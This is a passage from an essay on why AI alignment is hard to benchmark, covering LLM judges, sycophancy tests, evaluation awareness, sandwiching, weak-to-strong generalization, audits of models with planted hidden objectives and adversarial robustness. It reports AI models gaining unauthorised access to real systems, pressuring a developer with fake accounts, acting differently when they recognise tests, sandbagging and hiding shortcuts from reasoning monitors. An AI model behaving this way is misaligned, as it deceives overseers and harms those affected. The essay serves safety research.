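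Realistic work can still be scored. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

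Progress on the index was very fast, though slower than on ARC-AGI-3, and the scores clearly separate the leading models. Evaluators judge against the freelancers' finished work, which organisers can collect without writing an exact answer key. This takes far more effort than comparing two lists of digits, and it depends on the evaluators' ability to recognise good work.

### When the grader is no better than the model

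Evaluating answers becomes harder as models improve. Developers often use another language model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of such judges both to evaluate answers and to provide the reward in training. A model can then learn the judge's consistent mistakes in training, and the evaluation can miss them. Hardt writes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that model judges are also biased in their own favour.

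Statisticians can correct a judge's bias with a small number of human labels. The judge marks all the answers, people mark a random sample of them, and the difference between the two sets of marks shows how far off the judge is:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the sample.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 10,000 answers. If its pass rate on the 200 answers that people also marked is five percentage points higher than theirs, the corrected score is 85%. The best version of the method also gives the judge's marks less weight when they are less reliable.

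How many human labels this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. If the judge's marks cost practically nothing, n human labels become as informative as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels would be without a judge. A very good judge could therefore save nearly all the human work. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, even the best correction is worth at most a doubling of the human labels.

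A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the judge mismarks 10 in 100. At best, the judge catches all ten of the model's mistakes and also rejects ten good answers. Only half its rejections are correct, so ρ² is about 0.44, and 100 human labels combined with the judge's marks are worth about 180 human labels alone. If both error rates fall together, that number approaches 200 but never reaches it.

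In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings. Halving the cost of labelling is useful, but the limit is most likely to apply to the newest models, which developers most need to evaluate. The correction also relies on the human labels being correct, so it can't fix the judge's errors when people can't tell whether an answer is right.

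## Which of the method's conditions alignment problems lack

Only some alignment questions have answers that people can check. A fixed ground truth was one of six conditions that the 1992 digit test met or was meant to meet. The others were scoring that takes little effort, an agreed target, representative cases, a subject that does not react to the test, and failures that people can survive and learn from. Most alignment problems meet some of these conditions, but which ones they lack varies.

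### Nobody holds the answer key

DARPA's early speech tests used a script as the answer key. Telephone calls had no script, but human transcribers agreed closely enough that researchers could use their transcripts to tell a good recogniser from a bad one.

Whether a model is aligned depends on what it would do in situations that mostly haven't happened yet, so no organiser has the answers to hold back. Companies publish arguments instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, assesses the danger from the company's own Claude models. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on four kinds of evidence:

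- experience with earlier Claude models;
- experience with training processes that researchers designed adversarially;
- the particular training that the current models received;
- the results of an alignment assessment.

On their own, the adversarial training and the details of the models' own training support only a judgment of "somewhat unlikely". No one can check that judgment by counting, the way anyone with the transcripts can check a word error rate of 5%.

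METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

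A person can think that a risk is low and also that the evidence for this is poor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the true risk is high. If an assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 5% of the time when it is high, a result of "low" cuts that chance to about 0.6%. If it returns "low" 80% of the time even when the risk is high, the same result cuts the chance only to 8.6%. In the second case, a reader who thinks the risk is probably low would have thought so without the assessment.

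The reviewers were also less independent than a referee in a common task. Donoho's referee scores competitors on data they cannot access, whereas METR's reviewers worked only from a document Anthropic had written. Anthropic could veto their review or redact parts of it, though it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders had even worse evidence to judge by.

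People may disagree about how to label a model's behaviour even when it has clearly done something it shouldn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Nathan Calvin's criticisms of the company, including one about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that position. Nobody disputed which computers the models had entered. Whether breaking into a real system counts as misalignment when the instructions describe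 it as simulated depends on what "misalignment" means, and hiring more annotators would not settle that.

### Cheap scores for narrow questions

Some alignment failures are nearly as easy to score as digit recognition. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A tester can ask 1,000 factual questions with known answers, then ask them again after adding that the user believes a wrong answer. If the model gets 900 right the first time and then switches to the user's wrong answer on 120 of those, it has yielded on about 13% of the questions it could answer. A program can score the answers, and anyone can repeat the test on another model.

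This test works because the factual questions come with an answer key. A model can also flatter a user about a novel or a business plan, but to score that, a judge has to know how good the novel or the plan is. Two experienced editors may disagree about the novel, and it may take years to find out whether the business plan succeeds. A laboratory that reduces sycophancy on factual questions has solved a real problem, but it can't assume that it has also reduced flattery about people's work.

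Anthropic's report also discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms across many pieces of work. To score this, an expert would have to know how well the model could have done each piece. If a research project produces nothing useful, the model may have held back, or the idea may have been bad. Experts might need weeks to decide which, and might still be wrong.

Scoring can also require a lot of labor because there is so much to read. After finding the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million. One person spending five minutes on each would need nearly 400 working years to read them, so Anthropic had Claude review them. This greatly reduces the human labor, but the judge then comes from the same family as the models under investigation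 and may share their blind spots.

Slow scoring matters because hill-climbing needs so many scores. The speech laboratory in the earlier example made one attempt an hour and took about 1,400 attempts, or eight months, to halve its error rate. If a panel of experts needed two weeks to score each attempt, the same progress would take about 54 years.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on evaluations at METR, thinks the field is not yet ready for standardised scoring of the most serious risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. She considers most of the companies' safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove. She therefore argues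 that outside investigators should work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible.

Part of this proposal resembles DARPA's rule that speech researchers disclose their methods to one another. Cotra says AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for a competitor to copy the work. The companies could exchange such details without an answer key or a leaderboard.

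### Safer or just more capable

Speech researchers disagreed about nearly everything, but they agreed that a recogniser should make fewer mistakes. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that ImageNet gave full marks to a system that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. This odd scoring rule did limited harm because vision researchers also broadly agreed on what a good image classifier should do, and could see where the metric departed from it.

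Freiesleben and Zezulka call inferring performance on the underlying task from benchmark scores a conceptualisation inference. They give three conditions that together are enough to justify it: the benchmark captures the essential aspects of the task, the data adequately represent its categories, and the metric reflects what counts as doing well. ImageNet met these conditions only within limits, since about a fifth of its photographs could reasonably take more than one label. For alignment, the essential aspects are often unclear. A developer may want a model to refuse a request that a user wants it to carry out, and users may want things they would reject if they understood the consequences.

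Because of this uncertainty, people can mistake a more capable model for a safer one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined how far existing safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They compared dozens of models' safety scores with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with their training compute. Many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as an advance in safety.

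A rank correlation shows how this can happen. If d is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings of n models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose five models rank in the same order on a capability test and a safety test, except that the top two swap places. The Spearman rank correlation between the two tests is then 0.9. Someone who saw only the safety scores would see steady progress from the weakest model to the strongest, but most of that progress would have appeared without any safety research.

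A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, and its users benefit whatever the cause. If researchers dropped every such benchmark, they might neglect real problems that shrink as models improve but may not keep shrinking. Still, a company that wants credit for its safety work has to show that its model does better than others of equal capability. If models at that level usually score 70 on a safety test and the new one scores 75, only the extra five points need an explanation other than capability. Ren and colleagues go further and propose defining AI safety, as a field of machine learning research, by goals that are empirically separable from general advances in capability. This definition makes it much easier to measure what safety researchers have contributed, but it could leave out some of the problems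 that people most want solved.

A safety score can also improve without a matching improvement in safety. Suppose developers train a model that writes out its reasoning before acting. They mean to penalise it for taking shortcuts, but accidentally penalise what it writes in its reasoning too. Before this training, the model takes shortcuts on 40 tasks in 100 and mentions 30 of them. Afterwards, it takes them on 38 and mentions only 10, so a score that counts mentioned shortcuts improves much more than the model's behaviour.

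Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would see them fall by two thirds, although the model takes almost as many as before. Training has mostly taught it to leave them out of its reasoning, where a monitor would look for them. Developers can discover this only if they have another way to find shortcuts, so they could easily miss a similar mistake when they can observe a property only through the model's own account. The danger would grow if AI agents did the hill-climbing, because they could try far more changes against the same faulty score.

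### What a clean record can rule out

In the digit test, people could see how the training and test handwriting differed by looking at the sevens. It is harder to tell whether an alignment test is representative, because the failures that matter most may be very rare, or may appear only in models that don't exist yet.

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is

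(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance equal to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model with a rate just under this limit would still fail nearly 3,000 times a day if it handled a million requests a day. To lower the limit to one in ten million, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure.

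For many products, where a failure might be a rude reply, a limit on the failure rate of one in ten thousand may be good enough. But even one successful attempt to disable the company's monitoring may be too many, and few test programmes are large enough to rule that out by sampling.

Similar trials provide less evidence. If a tester rewords each of ten scenarios a hundred times, and the wording doesn't affect the model's behavior, the 1,000 trials provide only as much evidence as ten, and the limit is about 26%. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by one evaluation partner, so millions of transcripts from other kinds of work would have been poor evidence about that setting.

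The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If graders catch only a fraction s of failures, a clean record gives a limit of about

3/(sn).

Graders who miss half the failures double the limit. If they can't recognise any, s is zero and a clean record gives no limit. The lack of ground truth does the most damage in this case, because a larger sample can't make up for it.

Anthropic's search shows how hard it is to know s. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. The later, much larger search found all four again, and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but by the same formula, a search that finds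 four out of four incidents could still be missing up to 53% of such incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four before it began the larger search, so finding them again is weaker evidence that the search would find incidents it didn't already know about.

Developers can improve the sample by testing models on realistic conversations. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to predict how often a model would behave in given ways. Half the predictions were correct to within a factor of 1.5, but the method could not measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Such a simulation is much better than a few invented scenarios, but a failure too rare to appear in it may still occur often in a service with many millions of users.

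None of these limits automatically applies to the next model. Anthropic relies partly on its experience with earlier models, and acknowledges in its report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that nobody can directly test the assumption that cases come independently from one distribution. Researchers could at least collect more photographs and check whether the rankings held up, but they can't collect examples of what a future model will do.

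### Subjects that recognise the test

A language model can often detect from its instructions, or from an implausible detail in the scenario, that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A speech recogniser, by contrast, cannot distinguish a recording played by NIST from one played by a customer.

It affects scores only if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at a rate p in the others and in real use. The tests will then show a rate of

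(1 − a)p.

If the model recognises 40% of the tests, a true rate of 1% will be measured as 0.6%. This is a modest error for an estimate of risk, and someone who knew the share of tests recognised could correct it. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, the measured rate is a hundredth of the true one.

Rankings also become less reliable, because models differ in how well they recognise tests. A biased test can still put models in the right order if its bias is the same for every model, as in Raschka's example. But suppose model A recognises 30% of tests and misbehaves 1% of the time in real use, while model B recognises 60% and misbehaves 1.5% of the time. Their measured misbehaviour rates are 0.7% for A and 0.6% for B, so the worse model ranks first. If newer models are better at recognising tests, a leaderboard could show improvement across generations while behaviour in real use stays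 the same or gets worse.

In 2026, measurements from Anthropic suggested that this was a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined the company's published results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity had reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge had scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. More than two fifths of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with about a third for three earlier models.

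That does not mean the model misbehaved whenever it thought nobody was testing it. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested had changed the model's behaviour. Awareness may also have made the behaviour worse. The instructions in the four cybersecurity incidents described a simulation, and a model may attack a target it believes is simulated more readily than it would attack a real company.

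Two evaluators can explain the same improvement differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in one evaluation that Claude Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models did better. Training could have improved, or the models could have recognised the evaluation. A lower score is consistent with both explanations, so a developer needs other evidence to tell whether the new training works.

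METR (2026) had raised the same difficulty in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement with the report was that evaluation awareness might have made the alignment assessment less sensitive. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Developers can make tests more realistic, but models may also get better at spotting them. Developers can also aim for evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks this of Claude in the document that sets out how it should behave. If a model were invariant, it would not matter whether it could recognize a test, but confirming the invariance would require observing the model while it believed no one was watching.

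### When trial and error fails

NIST's digit recogniser misread thousands of characters, and its developers used the results to improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth notes that engineers in most fields work this way. They try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. If that works for AI alignment, he reasons, people will probably find the problems in time and survive. Most of the danger must therefore come from situations in which it doesn't work, so he thinks research should concentrate on those.

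Wentworth's readers already knew of two situations in which trial and error could fail. AI capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. Wentworth considers these obvious dangers, but he doesn't think they are among the most robust ways for trial and error to fail, and he describes several simpler ones.

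Developers may hide problems without meaning to. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated ones more likely, has the same effect. It fixes some mistakes that people notice and favours mistakes they systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither clever nor deceptive.

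Organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems. Wentworth argues that humanity has survived this only because it was hard to wipe out with the capabilities of the twentieth century.

Developers may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator, and the design works perfectly. The generator would also be easy to turn into a bomb, but the model never mentions this because nobody asks. Testing the generator as a source of power would not reveal this risk either.

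Wentworth argues that asking an AI system what to worry about is of little use to people who can't judge its answer. He gives the example of a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, charcoal and sulphur. One adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the mixing is a ceremony that lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell who is right, and hearing the two argue wouldn't help him much. He could mix the powder himself, but he would have to follow dangerous instructions from an adviser he has no reason to trust. He would also find it hard to choose a better adviser, because people who lack expertise have trouble recognising it in others.

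Some problems appear too slowly for a test to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the engine would not have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to appear.

Finally, people may not know what they want, a point Wentworth borrows from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. You can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because you can see whether he does, but you can't learn this way how to help him decide whether he should, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. Christiano expects institutions to keep pursuing measurable substitutes, such as profit or reported crime, and expects these to gradually stop matching what people cared about. He thinks people will be able to repair the measures for a while, but the system may eventually become too complicated for them to understand.

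These examples show convincingly that trial and error can fail, but Wentworth's advice about where to work also assumes that researchers can make enough progress on the cases where it does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that trial and error works for alignment, with a 2% risk of catastrophe if so, and a 20% chance that it doesn't, with a 50% risk. The total risk is 11.6%, and 10 percentage points of it come from the cases where trial and error fails. Yet a research programme that halved the risk in the easier cases would remove 0.8 points, more than the 0.5 points removed by one that cut the risk in the harder cases by a twentieth.

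There is also a strong argument that alignment problems will usually appear early and in a milder form, in models too weak to do catastrophic harm. Developers can then study them and try out solutions before the stakes rise. The events of 2026 give this some support. Models broke into real systems and pressured a real developer, but people found out, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic afterwards slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" despite some problems, but he remains very worried about future ones.

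Researchers can sometimes make a problem more open to trial and error. They can restate one that looks hopeless so that they can test simple solutions and look for counterexamples, or they can build a stand-in task whose answers they know. The more often they can do this, the fewer cases Wentworth's worry applies to.

I find this reply persuasive for problems that are visible in weak models and have the same cause in strong ones. If an agent ignores access restrictions today, developers have a chance to learn how to prevent it. The reply is much weaker for mild problems that persist because they are hard to see. A smaller dose of lead would have done less harm, but it would have taken longer to detect. A fix that only conceals the problem, such as teaching a model not to mention its shortcuts, would even remove the early warnings.

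METR's review suggests another limit. If today's risk is low mainly because models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about how a more capable model would behave. Developers need to learn from weaker models faster than stronger ones arrive. Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even for the next few months, because AI systems might suddenly begin to improve themselves.

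### Different problems, different gaps

Alignment problems lack different conditions, so no single remedy will work for all of them. For sycophancy on factual questions, researchers have an answer key and an automatic score, so they could run much the same kind of contest that speech researchers did. For sycophancy in advice on a business plan, they would mostly need better judges. Unauthorised actions are often easy to identify once found, but finding them takes a large, varied sample and a model that doesn't behave differently in tests. If a model behaves well only when its input suggests people are watching, a larger sample of the same tests won't help.

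The table compares several alignment problems with the digit test. Its entries are rough judgements about the methods available in late 2026. "Partly" covers cases as different as the digit test's unrepresentative handwriting and agents whose failures have so far been survivable but could become much more serious.

| Problem | Fixed ground truth | Cheap scoring | Agreed target | Representative cases | Passive subject | Survivable failure |
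|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Obeying plain instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sycophancy on factual questions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Sycophancy in open-ended advice | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Unmentioned shortcuts | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
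| Unauthorised actions by agents | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Work that experts cannot check | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Good behaviour only when watched | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Control of much more capable future models | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |

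## Safety problems rebuilt with known answers

Nobody can yet check whether people are properly supervising an AI system that knows more than any expert. But researchers can ask people to supervise a model that knows more than they do and less than an expert. The expert doesn't help them but can check their work afterwards, so the supervisors face something like the real difficulty. A stand-in task like this one has known answers, and researchers use it in place of an alignment problem whose answers nobody knows.

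Researchers can score many methods on a stand-in task, but the scores don't show whether the best method would work on the original problem. Anyone who doubted NIST's 1992 digit scores could test the same systems on real census forms. Alignment researchers mostly can't check their results this way, so they have to judge whether the results will carry over by how closely the stand-in resembles the original.

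### People supervising a model that knows more

Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of experiment in 2021. She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the design in detail:

1. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts.
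2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method they like, except consulting experts or anything the experts have written.
3. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts judge the results.
4. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment.

For instance, people with no medical training might try to make a model give sound medical advice, and doctors would grade the advice at the end. The goal is a method that works the first time and without the doctors, because nobody could grade the advice of a model that outperforms every doctor.

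Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version. Their participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. Another answered 100 questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. The model had the whole text, but participants had five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story.

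| | MMLU | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people voting, without the model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did clearly better than people alone or the model alone. On MMLU, they learned to trust it on single facts but not on arithmetic or long arguments. They also asked about each answer option in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

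However, participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they never had to judge for themselves whether their method was reliable. They might have judged badly, since when the four assisted participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on the stories. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of the ten participants, who scored 84% and 89% without help. The design requires people who know less than the model, but excluding the strongest participants makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help.

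Sandwiching provides a fixed ground truth, and failures are survivable because someone catches the mistakes before anyone acts on them. The cases are not representative, though, since the real problem concerns models that no expert outperforms. The model in this experiment also had no reason to mislead anyone. Bowman and colleagues suggest testing people on debates in which a model must sometimes argue as persuasively as it can for a wrong answer.

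### A weak model supervising a strong one

Experiments with people are slow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisors with a small language model, so that a computer could run the whole experiment:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
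3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the small model's accuracy and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct answers. Suppose the small model gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. Those are the PGRs that Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report for the best method people had tuned by hand and the best that AI agents found.

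A PGR near 1 means only that the student is close to its ceiling, and in this example it would still get a fifth of the questions wrong. The measure is also unreliable when the gap is small. With 1,000 test questions, chance typically moves an accuracy near 80% by about 1.3 points. That changes the PGR by 0.06 when the gap is 20 points and by more than 0.6 when it is 2 points.

The formula also applies to sandwiching. If the vote of four unaided people is the weak score and the experts' estimated score is the ceiling, the assisted voters recovered 0.50 of the gap on MMLU and 0.83 on the stories.

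A student might copy its supervisor, mistakes included, and end up with a PGR of zero. Or it might already be able to do the task from its earlier training, so that even poor labels are enough to indicate what people want. Burns and colleagues found some of both. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, although they also reproduced some of the supervisor's errors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the typical PGR was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident answers where the labels disagreed. No method worked everywhere, and this one slightly hurt the performance of smaller students.

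Results were much worse on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people will prefer. PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. Companies use such predictions to train their assistants, so the method did worst on the task closest to real alignment work.

Burns and colleagues also used the correct answers in ways that the original problem wouldn't allow. During training, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, using the correct answers to choose when to stop raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't count it as a method. But they did check their methods against the correct answers many times during development, while setting aside their largest model and about half the language tasks for later. This is a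 sensible way to rank methods, but a developer supervising a superhuman model would have to adopt the winner without any such check. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, that the supervisor has to be fairly good already and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be too easy. Large models have read a lot of human writing, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy than a small model's. They have also read many examples of people doing these tasks well, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A method can fail even on a bigger version of the same task. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas in Anthropic's production training, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

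The experiment is attractive because it provides a fixed ground truth, an agreed target and scoring that takes almost no human effort, for any pair of models and nearly any task. A good method would also be useful immediately, because companies could train today's models with cheaper labels. But the experiment still lacks representative cases, and it does not test a student that behaves well only while its supervisor is watching.

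### Faults that researchers plant

Researchers can estimate what share of faults investigators would catch by training a model to have a particular fault and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and then trained the model to conceal it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the way the model's answers earned reward. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. In a separate exercise that year by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could see only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

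Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Collecting more data is hard because a team that has learned the answer can't investigate the same model again.

AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One behaviour is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. Another is slightly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Some copies learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from invented documents that described it. Each copy then had one of two kinds of further training to stop it revealing the behaviour, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models in all.

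The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged any of them to be right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue.

Success depended strongly on how the researchers had planted and hidden the fault. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on models with the stronger training the agent did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. A laboratory that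 tested these tools only on the easiest group would have wrongly concluded that they also help on models with the stronger training.

Some tools failed because the agent misread good evidence. One model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Agents found it much easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one.

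The success rates don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted fault and the agent always makes ten guesses. A company auditing its own product doesn't know whether it has a fault, so it would also need to know how often the agent reports a fault in a sound model.

Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that arose during ordinary training might be more spread out and harder to find. Natural faults could also be easier to find, because nobody trains a model to hide them and many are in plain view. Success more than halves between the easiest and hardest groups, where researchers planted the same behaviours in different ways, so it could change just as much for faults that nobody planted. Researchers could partly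 test this by running the same tools on older models whose natural faults are now known.

Planting faults in a model gives researchers a known answer to score tools against, which they lacked before, and makes scoring easy enough to compare many tools. The models are also trained to conceal their faults, which makes this a better test than giving a questionnaire to a cooperative model. But they may conceal them less flexibly than a model that does so in pursuit of its own goals. The main gap is still the lack of representative cases.

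### Images altered to fool a classifier

A neural network that recognises a photograph of a horse may misread it after changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. This is one of the oldest safety problems in machine learning, and it has had a public leaderboard since 2020. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes how the leaderboard works.

The best-known ranking uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 255, and an adversary may move every one of them by up to 8 steps. The metric is

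robust accuracy = (images the network labels correctly under every allowed change) / (all images).

Nobody can calculate robust accuracy exactly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 settings, so a single image can have around 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions. Evaluators instead search for a version that fools the network, and count the image as correct if they don't find one. Suppose a network labels 93 of 100 unaltered images correctly and the search finds a way to fool it on 18 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 75%, but a better search that fools it on two more would lower this to 73%. The measured score is therefore an upper limit, and it can fall years after publication.

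A robustness test can't be a fixed list of images, because a change that fools one network may have no effect on another, and developers who had the list could train on it. NIST gave every entrant the same digits, but a robustness referee has to search for the worst images for each network separately.

Developers can also make the search fail without making the network harder to fool. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers defeated more than 50 defences published at leading venues by adapting their tests to the defence they were attacking. RobustBench's organisers therefore exclude kinds of network on which the standard search is unreliable. They run the search themselves, flag doubtful results, and invite outsiders to design a test for any entry. The leaderboard shows the lowest score anyone has obtained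 for each entry. The search methods need checking too, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a second leaderboard that ranks them.

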